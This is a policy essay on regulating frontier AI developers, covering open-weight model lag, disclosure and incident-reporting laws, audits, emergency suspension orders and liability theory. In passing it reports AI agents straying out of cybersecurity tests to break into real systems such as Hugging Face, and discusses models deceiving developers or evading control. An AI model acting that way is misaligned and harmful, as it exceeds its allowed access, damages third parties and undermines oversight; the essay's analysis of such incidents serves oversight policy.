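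A distilled model may also do well on the benchmarks its makers had in mind but worse elsewhere. Training a model to reason in many settings usually requires large amounts of trial and error as well as distillation. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold computing disadvantage several times smaller but does not remove it.

Ideas spread too. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Epoch doubts that the spread of ideas helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders can also read DeepSeek's papers and hire its researchers.

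Distillation weakens the chokepoint because a developer that sells access to its model also helps competitors copy it. A developer might lengthen the lag by looking for customers who send suspiciously large and varied batches of questions, or by offering its best model only to selected customers. But keeping models from the public would leave more capability inside a few companies, where outsiders know least about it.

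### Releases that nobody can reverse

A capability stays with a few companies only as long as every company that has it keeps it private. If nine developers keep their models private and the tenth publishes an equivalent one, anyone can get it, and nobody can recall the copies.

The developers of the leading open models have not relied heavily on safeguards so far. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

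Many of these developers are Chinese, which limits what an American or European law can do. On Raschka's index in December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model with 337, and Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model with 323. If Congress had banned Amazon from publishing Ergo, attackers could still have downloaded the stronger Chinese model. Buytaert argues in *Responsibility follows control* that a government should not block a release if this would merely move access to another country. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model made mass-casualty harm much easier, though he expected that one eventually would.

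Developers outside a regulator's reach can still be cautious. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to complete safety work. Companies also change their minds about openness for commercial reasons. Epoch AI describes how Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. A few executives' decisions could therefore change the lag abruptly, even if the technology stayed the same.

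American executives have had trouble predicting how long the chokepoint will last. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks. Axios treats this as a sign of how quickly the lead can shrink, but the government tests found the same model well behind on cyber skills. Barry's October estimate of six to seven months is also at the low end of Amodei's range.

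### The concentration of chips and money

The evidence that a few companies will continue to lead is stronger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI reports an even wider gap for OpenAI. In April 2026, Epoch expected that frontier companies would soon have individual data centres costing tens of billions of dollars and holding millions of chips. Few companies can raise that much money or secure the electricity to run such a site.

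Export controls and China's weaker chip industry make it hard for Chinese companies to catch up. Epoch thinks the computing gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the AI gap between the United States and China may be "actually widening". The leading companies could also use their own models to speed up their research, and they can run more copies than anyone else.

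The chokepoint's future is less certain over a longer period. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, although the American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict renting, and China may eventually make competitive chips. Pilz and colleagues add that nobody can increase spending exponentially forever. If the leaders' spending levels off, they will lose one of their ways of staying ahead.

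The concentration of computing power does much less to keep existing capabilities scarce, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched earlier frontier performance within a year. That finding dates from August 2025 and may not hold for long, complex attacks. But such attacks are cheap even on rented machines. AISI estimates that a full run on its simulated company network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far, but at that price an attacker could afford many more attempts.

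### Whether a few months are enough

Supporters of developer duties can accept that capabilities will spread and still value the delay before they do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". On this view, governments should use the time to prepare, because they cannot stop the spread indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues argue that defence depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to reach malicious users after a leading developer discovers it. They suggest requiring developers to test for such capabilities and share what they find.

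Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. A social media post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper on 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview from Anthropic in April. They disclosed about 120% more security flaws than expected from a comparison group of 267 Chinese technology companies, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. The increase was about 40% when the comparison group was 26 large companies from outside China. These figures are only suggestive, because Anthropic chose the participants and a company that discloses more flaws has not necessarily fixed them.

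The main objection is that a buffer of only months is too short. Its strength depends on what defenders have to do. Suppose they can fix half of the remaining vulnerable computers every month. After four months 6% are still vulnerable, and after seven months less than 1%. But a hospital that has to replace old equipment, at a rate of a tenth each year, will have replaced only 3% after four months and 6% after seven. The buffer could therefore be almost long enough to fix web browsers but far too short to replace medical devices.

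Even browser makers may not deliver security fixes fast enough. A software maker often publishes the code for a fix before its users receive the update, and an attacker can study the change to find the original flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Advance warning of the model's abilities then helps only if the software maker uses it to shorten the wait between fix and update.

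Events in the autumn of 2026 can support either side. People called October "Black October" after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were strained, but thinks this looks like the system working, since more people were finding and fixing flaws. He also expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, a few months will be useful to defenders but too short for them to finish finding and fixing flaws.

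Defenders are worse off in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for something an attacker designed with a weaker one. A delay is useful there only if governments use it for measures that work against many threats, such as detecting outbreaks early.

A duty to disclose new capabilities could give defenders a longer buffer without slowing the spread of those capabilities. The measured lags start when a closed model is released, but its developer has usually had it for some time by then. If a developer finds a capability three months before release and open models match it four months after release, telling defenders at discovery gives them seven months to prepare instead of four.

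Each new capability that appears first at a few companies gives defenders another period to prepare, so a permanent law can be useful even if no single capability stays exclusive for long. But the law's procedures have to be quick, because a year-long licensing review would outlast every lag in the table.

### What would show how long it lasts

Fixed tests of particular capabilities, such as AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, would be more informative than general indexes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, solved that network in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, according to Help Net Security. If the earlier lag of four to seven months holds, an open model should solve it between January and April 2027. If none has done so by the end of 2027, the chokepoint for advanced cyberattacks will look considerably more durable than the 2026 figures suggest.

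Restricted models provide a test of how much distillation matters, because competitors can't easily train on the outputs of a model that only a few approved customers can use. If open models still match restricted models as quickly as they matched publicly available ones, then distillation is not what keeps them close, and restricting access will not delay them much.

The most telling evidence about leadership would be a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power producing the best model on a private benchmark, which it could not have trained for. Epoch considers this unlikely but possible, especially after a breakthrough in methods. If the computing gap kept growing and no such model appeared for several years, it would be reasonable to expect the next dangerous capabilities to appear first at a few companies too.

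Whether the buffer is long enough depends more on defenders than on models. Governments could record how many hospitals, utilities and other important organisations are still exposed to a known kind of attack on the day an open model first becomes able to carry it out. Nobody appears to publish that figure now.

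## Disclosure, audits and orders to stop

So far, lawmakers have mainly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Of the three, only Illinois's law also requires a yearly outside audit. Congress is still debating whether the federal government should have a special power to stop a model.

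Disclosure requirements came first partly because they take the least evidence to justify. Supporters only have to show that developers know things that others need to know. To justify an audit, they also need a reason to doubt what developers disclose, and to justify an order to stop, they need evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

### Safety frameworks and model reports

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading control.

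AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Frontier developers must produce a model report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one. Every report must state the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) finds broadly similar requirements in New York's law and parts of the EU's AI Act.

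Article 55 of the EU's AI Act also requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risk and provide adequate cybersecurity. California mostly lets developers decide what to do and then requires them to do it.

An obvious objection to laws like California's SB 53 is that they reward good writing instead of safety. SB 53 even gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because it penalises large developers that break their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises to review every severe alert within 30 minutes, and another promises to review them "as appropriate". If both take a day, California has a clear case against only the first. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements doesn't help, because the vague promise may be true. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons, much as Anthropic weakened its voluntary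 policy on pausing in February 2026.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would narrow this loophole. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the Under Secretary would review them every year. New York could do something similar, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains.

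The quality of minimum requirements depends on the officials who write them. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to establish the office that would implement it. The bill sets no budget for the office, and the only fees it authorises cover the cost of registering developers. The sponsors' earlier draft, from June, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's existing AI testing centre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

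### Incident reports

The information argument is particularly strong for mandatory incident reports, because outsiders can infer little about a company's incidents from its silence. The American laws and the federal bill set the following deadlines and maximum penalties.

| Law or bill | General deadline | Deadline if life is in imminent danger | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
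| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 72 hours | 24 hours | $1 million per violation per day |

eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* gives New York's penalties, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the state's 24-hour rule. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) gives the deadlines in Illinois, and Latham & Watkins gives the penalties there. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay and can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

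The American states' penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as a large developer in California. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report under SB 53, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, theft of the weights or loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines using thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

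When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they injured nobody and did modest damage, so OpenAI could plausibly have argued that SB 53 did not require a report. California's attorney general would have had to rely on the deception category, and the two sides could then have disputed whether a cybersecurity test was "designed to elicit" what the agents did.

The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could claim that agents which had strayed out of a test were still under control because staff could shut them down.

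The bill's 72-hour reporting period also starts earlier than a cautious company might start it, as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI explained its 29-day delay in the Medicare case by saying it was validating and investigating the facts, which would be a weak excuse under this rule. It had documented the intrusion by 12 August, so if the intrusion counted as a loss of control, the report would have been due by about 15 August. OpenAI told the Australian agency 26 days after that. A delay of that length in reporting to Commerce could cost up to $26 million.

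But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department, and neither the bill nor California's SB 53 requires a developer to warn the victim. California's officials may pass reports to other state agencies or the federal government, and New York's office can pass them to other government bodies, but Services Australia would still have depended on an American official deciding to contact it. A separate duty to warn affected parties would have helped the agency more than a shorter deadline.

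### Whistleblowers

A developer that decides what counts as an incident can choose to overlook one. Its employees may still see the danger, so SB 53 protects some of those who report it. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

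Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Each quarter they must show the reports to their officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

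The protection is narrow. Suppose a product engineer with no safety duties finds logs of an agent breaking into a small website. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation of the law, but SB 53's additional protection for reporting a danger would not apply, because her job doesn't qualify. A safety researcher who found the same logs might not be covered either, since one hijacked website is far from a catastrophe. The law gives the least protection to people who report small incidents, which are often the most useful warnings.

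Other American proposals offer whistleblowers less. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists no section on whistleblowers. ArentFox Schiff reports that the June draft in Congress would have given employees who suffered retaliation double back pay with interest, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such provision. Article 87 of the AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive.

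### Whether disclosure changes conduct

Official evidence on SB 53 is due from January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly summary of incident reports and the attorney general must start doing the same for reports from employees. Both summaries will be anonymised, and the public-records law does not cover the underlying reports. The public will learn roughly how many incidents California reviewed, but may not be able to tell whether a particular developer reported on time. New York's first annual report is not due until 2028.

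It will also be hard to separate the law's effect from what companies were already doing. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law passed. If those companies publish frameworks in 2027, the law may have had no effect, or it may have kept them from stopping when competition increased.

The incidents of 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Anthropic searched its own test records because of OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, so one company's disclosure changed what another did. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it, so it is unclear whether the law prompted OpenAI's disclosure. SB 53 was also in force throughout the 83 days between the Medicare intrusion and OpenAI's message to Australia.

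The Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests that companies reveal more when somebody asks them specific questions and checks the answers. The average score rose by almost ten points once companies could respond to their provisional scores, though some of that rise may have come from corrected mistakes.

### Audits of compliance

Bommasani and colleagues argued for a "trust but verify" approach in their report to California's governor. They would first require companies to publish information to clear standards, then add ways to verify safety claims independently. They cite consumer products and the energy industry as cases where governments benefited from combining companies' expertise with outside checks.

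The economic theory of voluntary disclosure supports outside audits, because it holds only if deployers can check what developers publish. But SB 53 only requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators, so one that uses them very little could comply by accurately saying so.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the annual audits in Illinois begin a year after most of the law takes effect, which gives developers some time to prepare. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act also sets rules for the auditor's access to information and the publication of results.

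The FRONTIER Act would extend annual audits to large developers nationwide, which it defines as companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition would cover some well-funded laboratories that the states' revenue test misses, but not those with no revenue.

Under the bill, the auditor gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems, but the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

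An audit of this kind establishes whether a developer did what it promised, so a developer that promises very little can pass by keeping its word.

Auditors can also miss rare failures. In Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, six involved break-ins to real systems. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A more useful test would be to stage a fake break-in and see whether the developer's monitoring raises an alarm.

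An auditor may also hesitate to criticise a client that can replace it next year. This is a familiar problem in financial auditing, but the small number of frontier developers makes it worse. A firm with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. A regulator could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors itself, but the FRONTIER Act does not do this for these annual audits or for its stricter assessments.

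### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require "very large" developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions, including those for internal use, are good enough, and not only whether they keep their promises. A developer is "very large" if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

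The verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on that plan. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must send the government a summary of the report's key findings, along with the verifier's opinion. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

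This duty regulates conduct as much as disclosure, and the information argument alone cannot justify it. Supporters also need the capability argument or the pre-release argument to show that weak precautions at these companies could lead to severe harm.

Verifiers also need a standard they can apply. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, an expected loss of $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 10%, an expected loss of $100 billion. No existing test can reliably distinguish those probabilities for a new model, and many people would object to a 1% chance of disaster whatever the benefits.

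Bommasani and colleagues themselves say the science of evaluating AI lacks rigour. For now, a verifier could more credibly answer narrower questions, such as whether a test network can reach the internet or whether a thief with an employee's password could copy the weights. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments, so regulations could direct verifiers towards such questions.

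The scheme has other weak points. A very large developer doesn't need a verifier until a year after the government licenses one with room for new clients, so the duty never begins if no suitable verifier applies for a licence. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to respond, but sets no separate penalty for rejecting a recommended correction. The Under Secretary must, however, write rules on when correction is mandatory. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that they caused through wilful misconduct, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence.

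### Emergency orders and the court route

Audits and reports may come too late if a developer is about to publish dangerous weights, or if an internal system is already attacking other companies. The capability argument supports a power to block the release, and the pre-release argument supports a power to shut down the system.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would be as follows:

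1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of that request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
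4. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order before then. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of great harm. On a literal reading, a risk can be imminent even if the harm itself is far off. A Secretary could argue that any model able to help with a biological weapon presents such a risk on the day it is released.

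Courts would have little chance to correct a mistake during the first stage. A developer could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, no court would review it on any other grounds. The export order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could end before a judge reviewed it.

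If a 45-day suspension cost a developer and its customers $20 million a day, the total would be $900 million. If the feared disaster would cost $100 billion, the order would have to reduce the disaster's probability by at least 0.9 percentage points to justify that cost. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a power to order suspensions needs better evidence than a duty to publish does.

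Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would first need an order from a federal judge in Washington. To get one, it would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

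The draft builds on a framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts, that framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review covered developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

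Requiring a court order protects better against political misuse, which is a concern after the government's dispute with Anthropic. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within days, so the process need not be slow. But officials would have to persuade a judge who probably has no technical staff, perhaps using test results that only the developer fully understands. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making it harder for the government to repeat what it did in June. A compromise would let the Secretary act at once but require a judge to approve the order within a few days.

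Both proposals would also limit the government's power to restrict models. Anthropic's draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid that procedure by giving another reason, such as the danger of foreign military access that Commerce cited in June. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

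Opponents can fairly reply that nothing has happened yet to justify such an order. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This is a good argument against using the power on the evidence of 2026, but a weaker one against creating it. Congress would struggle to write fair procedures during an emergency, and without them officials may again use a law meant for something else. The record supports a high threshold and early review by a judge, and the FRONTIER Act falls short on both.

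A developer must also be able to carry out an order to stop. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. A developer could shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

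### A duty of care

Another approach is to require developers to be careful without specifying how. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, discussed such a plan in September 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test products.

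Such a duty would close the loophole SB 53 leaves for vague frameworks, because a developer could not lower the standard by rewriting its own plan. It could also apply before anyone was hurt. For example, before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests in July, an official could have asked what would happen if the agents reached the internet again. OpenAI might then have switched on monitoring that could have caught the Hugging Face attack early.

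The difficulty is the word "reasonable". Reuters could not determine what it means in the Senate proposal. Courts and regulators often judge reasonable care partly by what similar companies do, but in 2026 several leading developers relied on the same faulty test environment, so common practice would have been a poor guide to reasonable care. A strict official could instead treat every accident as proof of carelessness. Published minimum standards would help with both problems, but the negotiators would then be writing specific conduct duties after all.

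In SB 53, California's legislature declared that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". New York's legislature adopted the same idea, but neither enacted a general duty of care. The Senate proposal would create an enforceable one. The capability and pre-release arguments support such a duty better than the information argument does, because a developer that published everything could still be careless.

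### Federal bills and state laws in December 2026

None of these federal proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

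*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves her chances in Congress, but President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI. Anthropic's proposal was still an early private draft in November.

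As introduced, Trahan's rewrite would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. A state could argue, however, that obligations already in force are not new.

The bill's ban on state rules has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor. If the office's reading is right, there might be up to a year in which no American law requires them to publish a framework. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in place until its federal replacement begins.

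The rewritten version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A federal deadline of 72 hours would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours. Developers would dislike following several sets of rules, but that inconvenience has to be weighed against the chance that a weak or underfunded federal office would otherwise be the only one checking on them.

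## When lawsuits deter harm and when rules are needed

Minimum standards, audits and orders to stop all require an official, or somebody an official has licensed, to judge what a developer should do. Liability leaves that judgement to the developer, which decides how careful to be and pays for the harm if it decides badly. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in a classic article, published in 1984. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors:

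1. Whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk.
2. Whether the party could pay for all the harm it might cause.
3. Whether it might escape a lawsuit.
4. How much each approach costs to administer.

He concludes that society is broadly right to control ordinary accidents mainly through liability, and serious hazards to health or the environment through direct constraints.

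### How the two approaches go wrong

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three factors into a formula. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* that it will cause harm *h*. Society wants it to minimise

x + p(x) × h.

A company that faces only liability will instead minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

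where *q* is the chance that it is sued after causing harm and *y* is the value of its assets. It takes too little care if it might escape suit or could cause more harm than it can pay for.

A regulator can require a company to take care even if the company owns little. But in the model, the regulator can't tell which companies are more dangerous, so it sets one standard for all of them. As a result, the safer companies spend too much on care and the more dangerous ones spend too little.

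In Shavell's numerical example, an accident costs between $10,000 and $100,000, depending on the company. If the regulator acts alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care.

| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better approach if used alone | Best standard if used with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
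| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Combining the standard with liability works best in the first two rows. The standard can be lower than $86.12 because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it. In the last row, that threat is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, so adding liability has no benefit.

### Who knows more about the risk

The case for liability is stronger when the people who create a risk know more about it than a regulator does. Shavell gives the example of a tree in a backyard, where the owner knows far more than any agency could about the chance of it hitting the neighbour's garage. Frontier developers have a similar advantage because they hold the training records, test results and logs. A detailed rule might require an expensive safeguard that a particular model doesn't need and leave out a cheap one that it does need.

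Anyone who uses the information argument to support transparency but not liability needs a separate objection to liability, such as that developers couldn't pay or that courts would make too many mistakes. The information argument starts from the premise that developers know more than regulators. In Shavell's analysis, that premise is also a reason to let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay if they choose badly. Disclosure gives other people some of the developer's knowledge, but apart from the threat of bad publicity or lost customers, it gives the developer little reason to act on what it knows.

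Companies' better knowledge of their own risks is also a weaker reason to prefer liability for AI developers than for tree owners. In the model, regulation does badly because companies differ and the regulator can't tell them apart. An agency that supervised five or ten developers could study each one and adjust its requirements, which would be impossible with millions of tree owners.

Governments sometimes know more than developers, too. Shavell extends the model to a danger that only the regulator understands and that companies may underestimate. Regulation can correct their mistake, whereas liability makes them respond only to the risk they perceive. He notes that the regulator can't always fix this by telling companies what it knows, because the information may be too complex or technical. With AI, it may also be secret, such as intelligence about a hostile government's weapons programme.

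Some precautions require hardly any special knowledge. Everybody knows that driving fast past a school is dangerous, so a speed limit there needs little research. The same is true of a rule that developers must check a test network's internet connection before running a hacking agent on it. Choosing the best way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests is much harder, and a regulator would be more likely to get it wrong.

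### A developer that cannot pay in full

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a precaution that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. The expected saving to society is

0.05% × $1 trillion = $500 million a year,

or five times the cost. But if the developer has only $50 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected saving is

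0.05% × $50 billion = $25 million a year.

The precaution would leave the developer $75 million a year worse off, so liability alone won't make it act, even if it knows the exact risk and expects to lose every lawsuit.

The developer would need $200 billion at stake before the precaution paid for itself. Some developers may have that much to lose, because a ruinous judgment would also destroy the value their shareholders place on future profits. If that brought the total at stake to $300 billion, the precaution would save the developer $150 million, so the developer would take it. But it would still refuse a precaution that cost $200 million, even though society would gain from that one too.

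Liability works much better for smaller harms. Suppose the developer with $50 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and can halve that chance for $2 million. Doing so would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 million. Because the developer could pay the full $1 billion in damages, its expected liability would fall by the same amount, giving it good reason to spend the $2 million.

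In an article in Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer, so the developer has no financial reason to guard against an even higher death toll. The people who run the company may care for other reasons, but a legislature can't assume that their concern will always outweigh competitive pressure. Developers' inability to pay is a strong reason to regulate catastrophic risks directly, but it doesn't justify regulating ordinary harms that a large developer could afford to compensate.

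### Escaping suit and the cost of enforcement

A party that causes harm can escape a lawsuit if nobody can trace the harm to it, if the harm appears only after many years, or if the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which could come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

Misuse of AI can be just as hard to trace. The victim of a cyberattack may never identify the attacker, let alone the model or models the attacker used. Even when a developer's own agents do the damage, the victim may not notice, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents. A user whom a chatbot harms directly has a much better chance of proving where the harm came from. The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is therefore a stronger reason for rules on misuse and testing accidents than for rules on harm to the developer's own customers.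 A legislature can make lawsuits more likely by requiring developers to keep logs and warn victims.

Liability generally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while a regulator has to be paid every year. Shavell points out that liability would cost nothing to administer if the threat of lawsuits prevented all harm. But lawsuits are expensive when they happen. Several American estimates have put their administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

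This factor matters little for frontier developers because there are few companies to supervise. An early congressional draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, and even that would be a modest price for a meaningful reduction in trillion-dollar risks.

Courts also make mistakes, which Shavell's basic model leaves out. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from entering a market and innovating. When an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, they would reduce the penalties for companies that comply with safety standards, and sometimes exempt them from liability altogether. Shavell, by contrast, says that following the rules generally does not protect a company from lawsuits, and he thinks this makes sense because a minimum standard will be too low for the most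 dangerous companies. For AI, the choice between these views depends on whether courts are more likely to punish careful developers by mistake than regulators are to set the standard too low.

### Compulsory insurance

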